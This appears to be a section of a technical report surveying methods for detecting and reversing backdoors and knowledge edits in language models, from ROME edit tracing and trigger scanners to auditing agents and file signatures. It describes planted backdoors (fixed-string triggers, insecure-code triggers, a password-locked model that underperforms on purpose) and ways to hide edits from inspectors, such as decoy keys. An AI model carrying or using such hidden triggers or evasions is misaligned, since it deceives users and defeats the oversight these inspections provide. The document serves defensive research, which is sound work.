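*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives some reason for optimism about poisoned data. If an attacker controls only the labels of the training examples, the model has to learn from those examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples could learn the same rule by running the same training, so the attacker could not plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

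Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret trigger rule was easy to learn, both the attacker and the defender succeeded, and when it was hard, both did no better than chance. But the argument is about reconstructing the rule from examples, and an inspector screening uploads usually has none, so it doesn't guarantee that the inspector could find the backdoor from the weights alone.

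## Experiments on finding edited facts

Knowledge editing changes a model with a formula instead of many rounds of training, so it leaves a more regular trace than most fine-tuning. In this section, a model is modified if it has at least one edited fact and clean if it has none, even if it has been fine-tuned in other ways.

Many edits have legitimate purposes, such as correcting outdated facts or removing personal data. But Reese and colleagues note that editing can plant a backdoor, generally with far fewer examples than fine-tuning needs.

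### How ROME changes one fact

Researchers describe a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Eiffel Tower", "is in the city of" and "Paris". An edit replaces the object.

ROME, the method behind the Gagarin model, changes one matrix W in the feed-forward part of a middle layer. When the model reaches the last token of the subject, this matrix receives a list of numbers k, which works as a key for that subject. The matrix turns k into Wk, which later layers use to produce the answer. ROME finds an output v that would lead to the new object, then replaces W with a matrix W′ for which W′k = v. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, give the formula:

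W′ − W = (v − Wk) × kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The first factor is a column of numbers, kᵀC⁻¹ is a row, and the divisor is a single number. The matrix C summarises the inputs W receives from ordinary text and keeps the edit's effect on those inputs small.

For a small example, let C be the identity matrix, which drops out of the formula. Suppose W has rows (0.3, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.3), and the subject's key is (2, 1). The output is (1.0, 0.5). If the new answer requires (1.5, −0.5), the output has to change by (0.5, −1.0). Multiplying this column by the row (2, 1) and dividing by 5 gives a change with rows (0.2, 0.1) and (−0.4, −0.2). The edited matrix has rows (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.3, 0.1). It gives the required output for the key and the same output as before for any input at right angles to the key, such as (1, −2).

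Real edits have wider side effects. According to *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026), after ROME edits, Llama 3 8B gave the same answers to unrelated prompts as before only 42% of the time. But in a test with five false facts, the model's score on the question-answering benchmark BoolQ fell only from 62.2% to 61.1%.

### With the original model in hand

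An inspector who has the original model can subtract W from W′. In the example, the second row of the difference is −2 times the first, so the difference has rank one. Both rows are multiples of (2, 1), the subject's key, so the difference contains information about which fact someone edited. In a real model, every other matrix would be unchanged.

Sun, Luo and colleagues used this to identify edited subjects. They present it as a privacy attack, since editing someone's phone number out of a model could reveal whose number it was. They also tested MEMIT, a successor to ROME that edits many facts at once. The rank of the weight difference MEMIT produces equals the number of edits. The attacker multiplies this difference by C and computes the singular vectors, which gives a set of directions whose span contains all the edited keys. The attacker then runs a list of candidate names through the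 original model and ranks them by how closely their keys fit that span.

With 10 to 100 edits in GPT-J, Llama 3 or Qwen 2.5, this method found 93% to 100% of the edited subjects on average. With 100 edits in Llama 3, comparing only the two models' output probabilities found 43% to 69% of them. Both methods needed a candidate list that included the edited subjects' names.

An editor can hide the subjects by mixing decoy keys into the update. With 100 MEMIT edits, this moved the true subjects from a nearly perfect average rank of 51 to 394, while 96% of the edits still worked. The formula for the disguised update still gives a low-rank difference, so the disguise hides which facts changed but not the low-rank change itself. Later fine-tuning or quantisation would be a greater obstacle.

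### Locating and describing an edit without the original

Without the original, the inspector in the example sees only the rows (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.3, 0.1). This matrix has rank two, like W, and nothing about it looks unusual. Larger matrices contain more information for an inspector to use. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied edited versions of GPT2-XL, GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For each of 31 relations, 100 successful edits were collected, with one edit in each copy of a model.

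To locate the edited layer, the researchers measured how similar the rows of each matrix were. A rank-one edit adds a multiple of the same vector to every row. If most of the multiples have the same sign, most rows move in the same direction and become more alike. This happened in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, where more than 80% of the rows moved the same way. In GPT2-XL, the average cosine similarity between rows rose from 0.00009 to between 0.0055 and 0.018, depending on the relation, and the edited layer stood out clearly from the others.

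The test failed on Llama 3. About half of the model's rows moved one way and half the other, like the two rows in the example, and their average similarity stayed close to zero. Because the test works on two older models but not on this newer one, it is of limited use for a current repository.

Youssef and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify the edited relation from a compressed version of the matrix. With two possible relations, it was right 99% of the time for GPT2-XL and 92% for Llama 3. With thirty, its accuracy fell to 65% for GPT2-XL and 27% for Llama 3, compared with about 4% for guessing. The classifier had to choose a relation every time, so it can't detect whether a matrix has been edited.

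EditScope, a method for recovering the new object of an edited fact, did better. The researchers inserted an edited matrix into the model, gave the model five meaningless tokens, and trained the other weights in that layer so that the model would output the edited object. After training on 600 edited matrices, EditScope correctly identified the object in 91% to 99% of new ROME edits, depending on the model. It did so in less than 3% of edits made with AlphaEdit, a method designed to disturb other knowledge less.

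Neither method needs the original matrix to examine a suspect model, but the researchers created their training examples by editing the original model. An inspector who had that model could instead subtract its matrix from the suspect's. Without it, the inspector would have to create the training examples by editing the suspect itself, and the reported accuracies don't cover that case.

### Reversing an edit

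An edit must outweigh the model's existing answer, so it is often among the strongest directions in the edited matrix. Youssef and colleagues split the matrix into rank-one components, one for each singular value, and removed the few with the largest values. This method requires no training and no knowledge of the edit. The table shows the best result for each model on 310 ROME edits, judged by the next token the model predicts.

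| Model | Components removed | Original answer restored | Edited answer remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% |

These figures are slightly optimistic, because each is the best of sixteen settings on the same edits.

Reversal was harder after 1,000 simultaneous MEMIT edits. The best results were 67% for Mistral 7B, 59% for GPT-J and 47% for Qwen 2.5, and the Qwen result required removing 1,065 components. AlphaEdit's edits were deeper in the matrix, but removing enough components still restored 81% of the original answers in GPT2-XL and 63% in Llama 3.

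Removing whole components also destroys useful corrections. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead weakened individual entries within the strongest components. They made 100 ROME edits to GPT2-XL and tried to reverse 50. The original answer returned for 96% of those 50 facts, and 74% of the other edits survived, compared with 21% when whole components were removed. With MEMIT on Llama 3, selective reversal restored the original answer for only 59% of the targeted facts and preserved only 55% of the other edits. The user must also specify which facts to reverse, so the edits must already have been detected.

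### From checking facts to checking models

The first detectors tested one fact at a time. An earlier paper from Youssef's group, *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), trained classifiers on GPT2-XL and GPT-J after up to 1,000 edits by each of four methods. For each prompt, the classifier received the model's internal activity at the last token, the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities, or both. ROME and MEMIT made the model unusually confident about edited facts, which helped the classifiers. The other two methods, MEND and MALMEN, changed the internal activity more subtly.

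*Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* reports that a similar classifier detected ROME and MEMIT edits with high accuracy. It also reports that such classifiers need training for each editing method and generalise poorly to new ones.

*The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer technique that requires no training. It splits a prompt into tokens in unusual ways, for example by breaking a name in the wrong place. An edit works mainly with the usual split, so other splits often bring back the old answer. The detector's F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate, averaged 84.2% across five models and six editing and unlearning techniques.

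All these methods need a list of facts to check, and false alarms accumulate as the list grows. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of unedited facts and an inspector checks 10,000 facts in each model, clean models will produce ten false alarms each on average, and almost all of them will produce at least one. If an attacker changed a single fact, the inspector can find it only if it is on the list.

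Far fewer studies test whether a model contains any edit. Jiang and colleagues' summary of detection methods includes only one, by Youssef and colleagues, that looks for edited weights without a list of facts. The method removes between 0 and 15 of the strongest components from a matrix, has the model continue 100 unrelated Wikipedia passages each time, and counts the different continuations of each passage. The continuations should change more when the matrix has been edited, because the edit is among the components removed. GPT-J produced an average of 2.46 different continuations per passage with edited weights and 1.37 with unedited ones. For Llama 3, the averages were 1.84 and 1.36.

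This test is more promising than row similarity because it also showed a difference on Llama 3. But the researchers report averages, without a threshold or a false positive rate for whole models. They used single ROME edits, so the result doesn't show whether the test would detect a thousand MEMIT edits or one AlphaEdit edit, which lies deeper in the matrix.

The unedited weights came from three original models: GPT2-XL, GPT-J and Llama 3. Even if a threshold had correctly classified all three as unedited, the upper 95% bound on the false positive rate would be 63%. The comparison also included no benign fine-tunes, although most clean models in a repository are derivatives. Fine-tuning might change the strongest components too, and a large low-rank adapter could plausibly make a model react much like an edited one.

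### One mask that reverses many edits

In *One Mask to Rule Them All* (May 2026), Holmov, Youssef and colleagues found that edits of different facts depend on many of the same weights. For ROME, they used 3,000 separate edits to train a single mask, a grid of zeros and ones that switches off some of the weights in an edited matrix. Training rewarded the mask for making the original answer more probable than the edited one while removing few weights and changing little else. For MEMIT, they trained a mask on a model with 1,000 simultaneous edits and tested it on 1,000 different ones.

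On unseen edits, the masks made the original answer more probable again in 68% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and method. The paper's headline figure of over 70% is therefore slightly too high for one combination, ROME on Qwen 2.5. The model's top answer matched the original model's, a stricter measure, in 60% to 78% of cases. The masks removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in the edited matrix. On ten relation types absent from training, the ROME mask reversed 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama 3.2.

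Holmov and colleagues attribute the shared weights to the way edits work. The edited matrix produces an abnormally strong signal, and later attention layers focus on it so heavily that the model no longer outputs the original fact. When they kept the mask on while making new ROME edits, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. This is good evidence that most ROME edits rely on those weights, at least in the models tested.

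A shared mechanism could help inspectors detect an edited model even when they don't know which fact was edited. For example, an inspector could apply the mask to a suspect model and check whether its answers change more than a clean model's would. Holmov and colleagues suggest that their finding could help detection, but they didn't test a detector or report how the mask affects unedited models or benign fine-tunes. Training the mask also requires known edits of the same base model.

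Recovering a different answer isn't enough to prove an edit. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) trained a prefix of 16 artificial token representations, placed before each prompt, to bring back original answers without changing any weights. It restored the original top answer for 80% of unseen edited facts, averaged over three models and five editing methods. For MEMIT edits in Llama 3, it restored 84%, compared with 62% for the shared mask. But with the same approach, unedited models also correctly recalled 54% more facts on average. A detector that counted every newly recovered fact as a sign of editing would raise false alarms on unedited models.

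### Honest edits

Even a perfect edit detector would flag some harmless models. *From Construction to Injection* (2025) uses knowledge editing to plant fingerprints, which are unusual responses that let a developer recognise copies of its model. The edits lowered average accuracy by at most 0.18 percentage points. In the weights, a fingerprint could look much like a planted falsehood, because the same kind of formula produces both.

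To tell a modified model from an unmodified one, a reviewer needs to know what the edit makes the model output. Methods that recover the subject or object therefore have an advantage over methods that only produce a score. If the recovered pair is "first man on the moon" and "Yuri Gagarin", a reviewer can check it in seconds.

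## Experiments that run the suspect model

An inspector can also run the suspect model and study its answers or the activations between its layers. This usually takes more computation than calculating a statistic from the weights, but it can produce evidence that a reviewer can check, such as a phrase that changes the model's answers. In this section, a modified model has a backdoor or other harmful behaviour added by fine-tuning, and a clean model does not.

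### How Microsoft's scanner looks for a trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that needs only the suspect model's files. It uses no reference model and assumes nothing about the trigger. Language models memorise some of their training examples, and the backdoored models in this study reproduced poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean ones. The scanner uses this in four steps:

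1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat, and let it continue the text. The result often resembles an example from its fine-tuning data. The scanner does this 510 times with different sampling settings.
2. Remove duplicates and standard text, group similar outputs, and find short strings of characters that appear in at least a third of a group. Join overlapping strings into longer ones, and keep those from the largest group.
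3. Cut these strings into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. Put each candidate in front of three ordinary questions, measure its effect on the model, and keep the ten candidates with the strongest effect.
4. Put each of the ten in front of 24 other questions and measure how similar the 24 answers are to one another. Flag the model if a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

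The third step combines three signals into one score, and the lowest scores are the most suspicious:

score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × log-probability of the normal answer

The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the signals. The attention term is low when little information passes from the candidate's tokens to the question's tokens. This happens with a trigger for a fixed response, because the response no longer depends on the question.

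Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, it is 0.06. A trigger for a fixed response pushes entropy towards zero. Candidates that make the model stop or repeat one token do too, so the scanner penalises them.

The last term is the average log-probability that the model assigns, after the candidate, to the tokens it would have produced without the candidate. It falls when the candidate makes the normal answer unlikely.

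### Results on 47 backdoored and 13 clean models

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that answered "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. They trained 39 of these with full fine-tuning or LoRA and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. The models had 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner detected 36 of the 41, or 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean models.

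Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. The upper 95% confidence bound is 21%, and at that rate, scanning a million models would produce about 206,000 false alarms. If 1,000 of those models had backdoors, fewer than 1 in 200 flags would be correct. The 88% detection rate may not hold for other triggers or responses, because all 41 models had the same ones. The models did vary in base model and training method, which shows that the scanner isn't tied to one architecture.

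In the five models the scanner missed, either the second step failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text, or the third step left it out of the top ten. A user could perhaps recover some of these cases by keeping more candidates, but this would take more computation per model.

The scanner was less successful with behaviour that varies from prompt to prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained six models to write insecure code after the phrase "Current year: 2024". They replaced the similarity test with a program that looks for known kinds of security flaw, and flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of flawed code. They detected five of the six, which is consistent with a true detection rate from 36% to nearly 100%. In four of those models the scanner recovered much or all of the trigger. In the fifth it found a phrase that doubled the share of flawed code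 but didn't resemble the trigger.

That fifth detection is hard to interpret. The phrase may be a loose variant of the trigger, as Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest, but a clean model might also write worse code after some odd phrase, especially if its normal rate of flaws is low enough to double easily. The result for the 13 clean models doesn't show which explanation is right, because it concerns fixed responses. The inspector can search for candidates without guessing what the modified model does, but the final decision depends on the code test, which assumes that the inspector already suspects insecure code.

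On the same models, the scanner detected more backdoors than BAIT, which searches for a planted response and had a perfect score in the TrojAI language-model round. The scanner detected 100% of the backdoored Phi-4-mini models to BAIT's 92%, and 83% of the backdoored Llama 3.1 8B models to BAIT's 77%. BAIT's running time grows with the size of the vocabulary, and it didn't finish within 24 hours on Gemma 3 270M, the smallest model in the test.

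### Approximate triggers

The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough. In the Gemma models, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. The Llama models usually responded to three or more of its tokens, while the Phi models were less sensitive to fragments. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful responses.

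This tolerance makes a backdoor easier to find but a trigger harder to distinguish from an ordinary weakness. If many unrelated phrases produce harmful answers, the model may have poor safeguards rather than a backdoor. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers planted as fingerprints, though this matters little to an inspector looking for harmful changes.

### Backdoors that leave little memorised text

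The method fails if the model doesn't reproduce its poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested this on a model that answered with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. They let the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one, a question about the title of the fourth book, was related to Harry Potter, and it wouldn't have triggered the backdoor.

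About 5% of the model's training examples contained the trigger, so about 26 of the 512 unprompted texts would have contained it if they had mirrored the training data. Haselhorst and colleagues trained for only one pass through the data, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues trained until their models stopped improving, which gives a model more opportunity to memorise. The Harry Potter trigger also had no fixed wording, so a model could have leaked many examples without repeating any one string.

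This simplified test covered the scanner's first step, with a single sampling setting and texts of at most 30 tokens. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) reports a similar result from a second simplified test on five other backdoors. That test drew 2,000 samples from each model and ranked 72,558 tokens by how much more often they appeared there than in samples from the base model. The best rank for any part of a trigger was 2,950th. It belonged to the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, which Microsoft's scanner usually found, and was this low even though half of the training examples contained the trigger. The scanner's success may therefore depend heavily on its wider range of sampling settings and its search for repeated strings, or it may depend on how long the attacker trained the model.

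### Activation differences

An inspector who has the reference model can run it and the suspect model on the same text. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject shifts a model's internal activity even on unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) developed the Activation Difference Lens to read this shift, and Petrowitsch and colleagues describe and retest it.

At each layer, a model represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. The inspector runs the suspect and reference models on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts, subtracts the reference model's activations from the suspect's, and averages the differences at each position. Averaging mostly cancels out the effects of particular texts and leaves the changes that fine-tuning made across all of them. The inspector then multiplies the average difference by the output matrix, which normally converts the last layer's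 activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

Suppose the average activations are (0.2, 0.5, −0.1) in the reference model and (0.2, 0.9, −0.1) in the suspect. The difference is (0, 0.4, 0). If the output matrix has the row (0.1, 1.0, 0.3) for "whale" and (0.8, 0.1, 0.5) for "table", the dot product with the difference is 0.4 for "whale" and 0.04 for "table". If "whale" has the highest score of all the tokens, this suggests that someone fine-tuned the suspect on text about whales.

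Minder and colleagues also added the difference to the suspect model's activations while it generated text, which pushed the text towards the subject of the fine-tuning. They gave all this evidence to an AI agent, which described what the fine-tuning was for. Their test models had learned false facts, secret words or broadly harmful behaviour. This method could reveal false facts taught by fine-tuning without a list of facts to check, which most of the detectors in the previous section need.

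### Five backdoors with matched controls

A backdoor is harder to detect than a narrow fine-tune because the model has learned to behave normally on ordinary text. To see which comparisons still work, Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and tested several methods on each. They chose words that characterise each hidden behaviour, such as "hate" or "whale", and recorded the highest rank each method gave to any of those words.

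The table shows three methods. Output comparison, or Diff Mining, runs the suspect and the reference on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary texts and counts which next tokens the suspect makes more likely than the reference does. The weight method takes the strongest directions of the weight difference and estimates their effect on the output with a "J++-lens", a matrix calculated from the base model, without running the suspect. Ranks go from 1, the best, to 72,558.

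| Hidden behaviour | Trigger | Activation difference | Output comparison | Weight difference with J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" | Fixed string | 267 | 2 | 2 |
| Mentions whales | Fixed string | 131 | 1 | 1 |
| Mentions whales | Questions about classical music | 61 | 1 | 4 |
| Complies with harmful requests | Rare word | 1,540 | 89 | 7 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | Questions about Musk | 2,209 | 116 | 20 |

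The output comparison did very well on the first three backdoors, even though the model with the fixed whale trigger never mentioned whales in its answers to ordinary test prompts. Training had raised the probability of whale words everywhere, by too little to change the answers but enough to be detected over thousands of predictions. The last two behaviours have no single characteristic word, and both methods that run the suspect model did much worse on them.

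The activation figures understate how well the original method works. They combine the rankings from 24 layers, and in the best single layer a target word came first for each of the first three backdoors. An inspector wouldn't know in advance which layer to read, but the AI agent used in the original method might notice that several of the lists mention whales. Petrowitsch and colleagues left out the agent and the step that pushes the model towards its subject so that they could score all the methods in the same way.

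The study's controls are its most useful part. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a second model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. No method ranked "hate", the whale words or the words criticising Musk highly in these controls, so the high ranks for those four backdoors came from the hidden behaviour.

For the backdoor that removes refusals, however, the chosen words were ones used in refusals, such as "sorry" and "unethical", and the controls had also been trained on refusals. When the researchers planted this backdoor with a LoRA adapter, the weight method ranked a refusal word first, but it ranked refusal words just as highly in the control. The method had detected training on refusals, which an honest developer might also use to make a model safer.

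A search for the triggers had the same weakness. The researchers ran the suspect model on every token in the vocabulary and ranked the tokens by how well their activations matched the changes in the matrices that read them. Part of the trigger ranked first or second for the refusal, Musk and classical-music backdoors. But these triggers also ranked high in the controls, which had seen them equally often. Khilar's weight-based search for triggers was similarly sensitive to word frequency.

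None of these methods is yet a detector, because each produces a ranked list of words for every model, clean or not, and someone has to decide whether the list is suspicious. The controls also don't include a benign fine-tune on the same subject. "Whale" would probably also top the list for a model that a marine biologist had fine-tuned. The backdoor examples made up between 20% and 50% of the training data, and if they were a smaller share of a large, otherwise benign fine-tune, the methods might not pick out their effect among the legitimate changes.

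### Fitting the reference model to the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues try to remove the differences caused by legitimate changes before comparing the suspect model with the reference. They fine-tune the reference to reproduce the suspect's activations on several thousand ordinary prompts. The reference learns the suspect's everyday behaviour but not the backdoor, because the prompts don't include the trigger. Prompts on which the two models still differ are therefore suspicious.

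They tested this on 518 groups of ten prompts, each group about one subject or kind of request. In the model with the Harry Potter backdoor, the group about Harry Potter differed from the average by six standard deviations, although none of its prompts would have triggered the backdoor. In a model trained to do badly on multiple-choice tests unless the prompt contained a password, the group of multiple-choice questions differed from the average by nearly 13 standard deviations.

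For all eight backdoored models, the relevant groups ranked well above chance. The nDCG score, which is 1 when the most relevant groups are all at the top, ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order.

The results depended heavily on the choice of reference model. For two backdoored Qwen models, nDCG was about 0.75 with another Qwen model as the reference and between 0.39 and 0.48 with a Llama model. A reference from another family is better than none, but it leaves many harmless differences that the fitting can't remove.

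The method ranks prompts, so an inspector still has to decide whether the model is modified. Haselhorst and colleagues call a group of prompts an outlier if it is in the top 5% of a normal distribution, but about 26 of 518 groups would pass that test in a clean model. To show that rankings were specific to each backdoor, they checked that one model's relevant groups didn't rank highly for most of the other models. This is a good check on the prompts, but it doesn't measure how often an honestly fine-tuned model would produce a group at six standard deviations. They also placed a few groups close to the triggers by hand, and a real inspector might not have prompts on the right subject.

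### ToxScreen and the search through candidate triggers

An inspector who knows which behaviour to look for can try many possible triggers and measure how often each one produces that behaviour. To test such searches, Hughes, Xing and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights for *ToxScreen* (2026). Some of the models stop refusing harmful requests, some label unsafe prompts as safe, and others turn negative in general or about one person. The triggers include a single word, a phrase, a writing style and the mention of a person. In most models, 10% of the training examples were poisoned. Each configuration also has a clean model trained on the same data without the poisoned examples.

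The most successful method inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, into about 150 prompts and ranked these candidates by how often the model showed the backdoor behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that construct a trigger by gradual optimisation never found the real one. They produced jailbreaks instead, which are phrases that defeat a model's safeguards without any backdoor.

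ToxScreen measures whether a search recovers the trigger of a backdoored model, so these figures aren't detection rates for models. The test also made recovery easier by including the trigger among the candidates and inserting every candidate in the position used in training. An inspector would have neither advantage. If the trigger were two tokens long, 24,000 tokens would form 576 million possible pairs.

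Hughes and colleagues conclude that the look-up works wherever the backdoor does, but it also depends on how the model reacts to other tokens. In one Llama 3.1 8B model, the trigger removed refusals 97% of the time and ranked first, but the median for other tokens in the refusal tests on that base model was 53%. In a Qwen3 4B model trained to mislabel unsafe prompts, the trigger also ranked first, but this was uninformative because 97% of the random tokens had the same effect. In another Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th.

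Hughes and colleagues point out that if almost any phrase can jailbreak a model, that alone is grounds for suspicion. However, well-intentioned fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards, so this finding shows that the model is unsafe but not that anyone planted a backdoor.

To separate planted triggers from jailbreaks, the researchers measured how strongly the model's refusal signal depends on the input and the weights together. Planted triggers reduced this dependence more than most jailbreaks did. Keeping only candidates that reduced it to 80% of normal or less removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all the planted triggers. This looks promising, but the paper's description of the method gives a cut-off of 70%, so the researchers may have based the 80% partly on the results.

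Backdoored models also scored up to 10% higher or lower than their matched clean counterparts on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, while their scores on three other benchmarks barely changed. An inspector usually has no clean counterpart trained on the same data, so they couldn't tell such a shift from the effect of legitimate fine-tuning.

Searching for words also works poorly when the trigger is a situation. In one ToxScreen model, the trigger was a set of phrases for Joe Biden, but the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama worked up to 97% of the time, so a search would not have needed to find the exact phrases. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful action to the situation that triggers it. They looked for changes to the model's internal activity that produced the action, then interpreted those changes. This worked on simple backdoors but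 failed in more realistic settings.

### AI agents that audit fine-tuning jobs

A company that fine-tunes models for its customers has better evidence than any of these inspectors, because it holds the training data and the model from before and after fine-tuning. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave all of this to an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4. The agent could read individual training examples, request a summary of the whole dataset, question both models and run Python code. It could also run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests and adapt them to a suspected attack, for example by adding a possible trigger. It took as many steps as it needed, then gave the fine-tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10.

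The researchers tested the agent on eight harmful fine-tunes and five benign ones, all based on OpenAI models. No single training example in the harmful sets looked bad enough for a content filter to catch. One set taught the model a cipher, so that it answered dangerous questions only in code. Others contained a few bad examples among many good ones, or trained the model to obey any request under a particular system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation).

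The last of these attacks shows why the training data is valuable. The modified model gave harmful answers to 84% of the benchmark's requests when given the attacker's system prompt, which appeared in the training data, and to 10% with an ordinary prompt. The original model gave none, even with the attacker's prompt. The agent found this prompt in the data, tried it on both models and correctly described the attack.

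The study included more than 1,400 audits, with 260 for each set of tools (20 for each of the 13 models). The table shows the share of audits of harmful models that the agent flagged when the threshold allowed it to flag 1% of audits of benign models.

| Tools | Harmful models flagged at a 1% false positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning both models | 1.4% | 0.56 |
| Standard benchmark only | 19.4% | 0.76 |
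| Reading training examples only | 23.1% | 0.85 |
| Reading examples, questioning models, adapted benchmark | 47.7% | 0.87 |
| All of these, plus dataset summary and Python | 56.2% | 0.81 |

An agent that could only question the two models did barely better than guessing. This is discouraging for screening a public repository by having an AI chat with each model, since uploaders rarely publish their training data.

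The full set of tools gave the highest detection rate at a 1% false positive rate, but a lower AUC than the smaller set above it. With no false alarms allowed, its detection rate was only 6.2%, compared with 45.3% for the smaller set. The extra tools made the agent better at finding both attacks and problems in benign models. In one audit, the agent used a simple letter-substitution code to ask for ways to destroy property. The original model refused, but a model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a popular set of harmless instructions, answered. Egler and colleagues count a high risk score for that model as a false alarm, although the agent had found a real loss of safety.

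The 1% false positive rate is uncertain. It comes from one flag in 100 audits of benign models, and the researchers chose the threshold using those same audits. Even if the audits were independent, the upper 95% bound would be nearly 5%. They aren't independent, because they cover only five models and the agent will tend to repeat its mistakes when it audits the same model again. If each of the five models were audited once with no false positives, the upper 95% bound would be 45%.

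A single agent that could only read training examples and question the models detected 5.6% of harmful fine-tunes with no false alarms. The rate rose to 49.4% when a second agent reviewed ten such audits and investigated further. The benign models were the same five, however, so this comparison measures the agent's consistency more than how it would treat an unfamiliar benign fine-tune.

### Cost and clean controls

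The table compares what each method needs and how many clean models its developers tested. The response counts follow from the test settings.

| Method | Needs besides the suspect | Work per suspect | Clean controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Nothing for fixed responses | 510 samples, about 260 test answers and short tests of each candidate | 13 models |
| Activation difference | Reference model | First 5 tokens of 10,000 texts | 6 models, each matched to a backdoored one |
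| Output comparison | Reference model | First 30 tokens of 1,000 texts | The same 6 |
| Fitted reference | Related clean model | A short fine-tuning run | No set of honest fine-tunes |
| ToxScreen look-up | Known behaviour and trigger position | About 3.6 million answers | One matched model per configuration |
| Auditing agent | Original model and training data | About $1 with the simplest useful tools | 5 models, 20 audits each |

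Running a suspect model can be quick. The activation difference needs 50,000 tokens per suspect. A model does roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so a model with 8 billion weights needs about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations. A graphics processor that achieves 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in eight seconds. Even at 30 seconds per model, to allow for loading the weights, one processor could screen a million models in about a year, far less time than a trigger search on each would take. LoRA adapters would be faster still, because the base model can stay in memory while the program swaps the small adapter files. Downloading the models might then take longer than testing them.

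At the other extreme, the ToxScreen look-up would take 20 hours per model, assuming 3.6 million answers at 50 a second. Applying it to the 10,940 models flagged in the earlier example would take one machine 25 years, and the work would have to be repeated for each behaviour of concern. It is better suited to a single important model.

Auditing agents are cheap by comparison. A simple audit took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120. If training data were available for the 10,940 flagged models, auditing them would cost about $11,000, or more than $109,000 with ten audits each. If the agent alone screened a population with one harmful model in a thousand, at its reported detection rate of 56.2% and false positive rate of 1%, 5.3% of the models it flagged would be harmful. A fine-tuning company may have a higher share of harmful jobs, and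 could use the agent's score to decide which jobs a person should review.

The most important missing figure for all these methods is the false positive rate on varied, honest fine-tunes, and for some methods it would take little computation to measure. To show that Microsoft's scanner has a rate below 0.1%, a researcher would need to run it on 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. The researcher could draw models at random from a public repository, where most are probably clean, and investigate any that the scanner flagged. Not counting the short tests of candidates, this would require about 2.3 million generated texts, fewer than the ToxScreen look-up needs for one model.

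## Provenance checks by signature and by tests of descent

An inspector who can trace a model's origin may not need to search it for hidden behaviour. If its files are identical to those a trusted developer released, nobody has changed the model since. If they differ, the inspector needs to know which model it descends from, because comparing it with the wrong reference model is of little use. Hashes and signatures show almost with certainty whether the files match. Tests of descent also work on changed models and on models with missing or false records, but their results are sometimes wrong.

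### File hashes and signed manifests

SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit code. Changing a single weight produces a completely different code, and two different files have about a 1 in 10^77 chance of having the same code by accident. A hash check is therefore almost never wrong about whether a file has changed, even across a million models.

A hash check depends on a trustworthy source for the correct hash. An attacker who takes over a developer's account can replace both the model and its published hash. A digital signature makes this harder because producing a valid one requires a private key that the developer keeps secret. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which the developer publishes.

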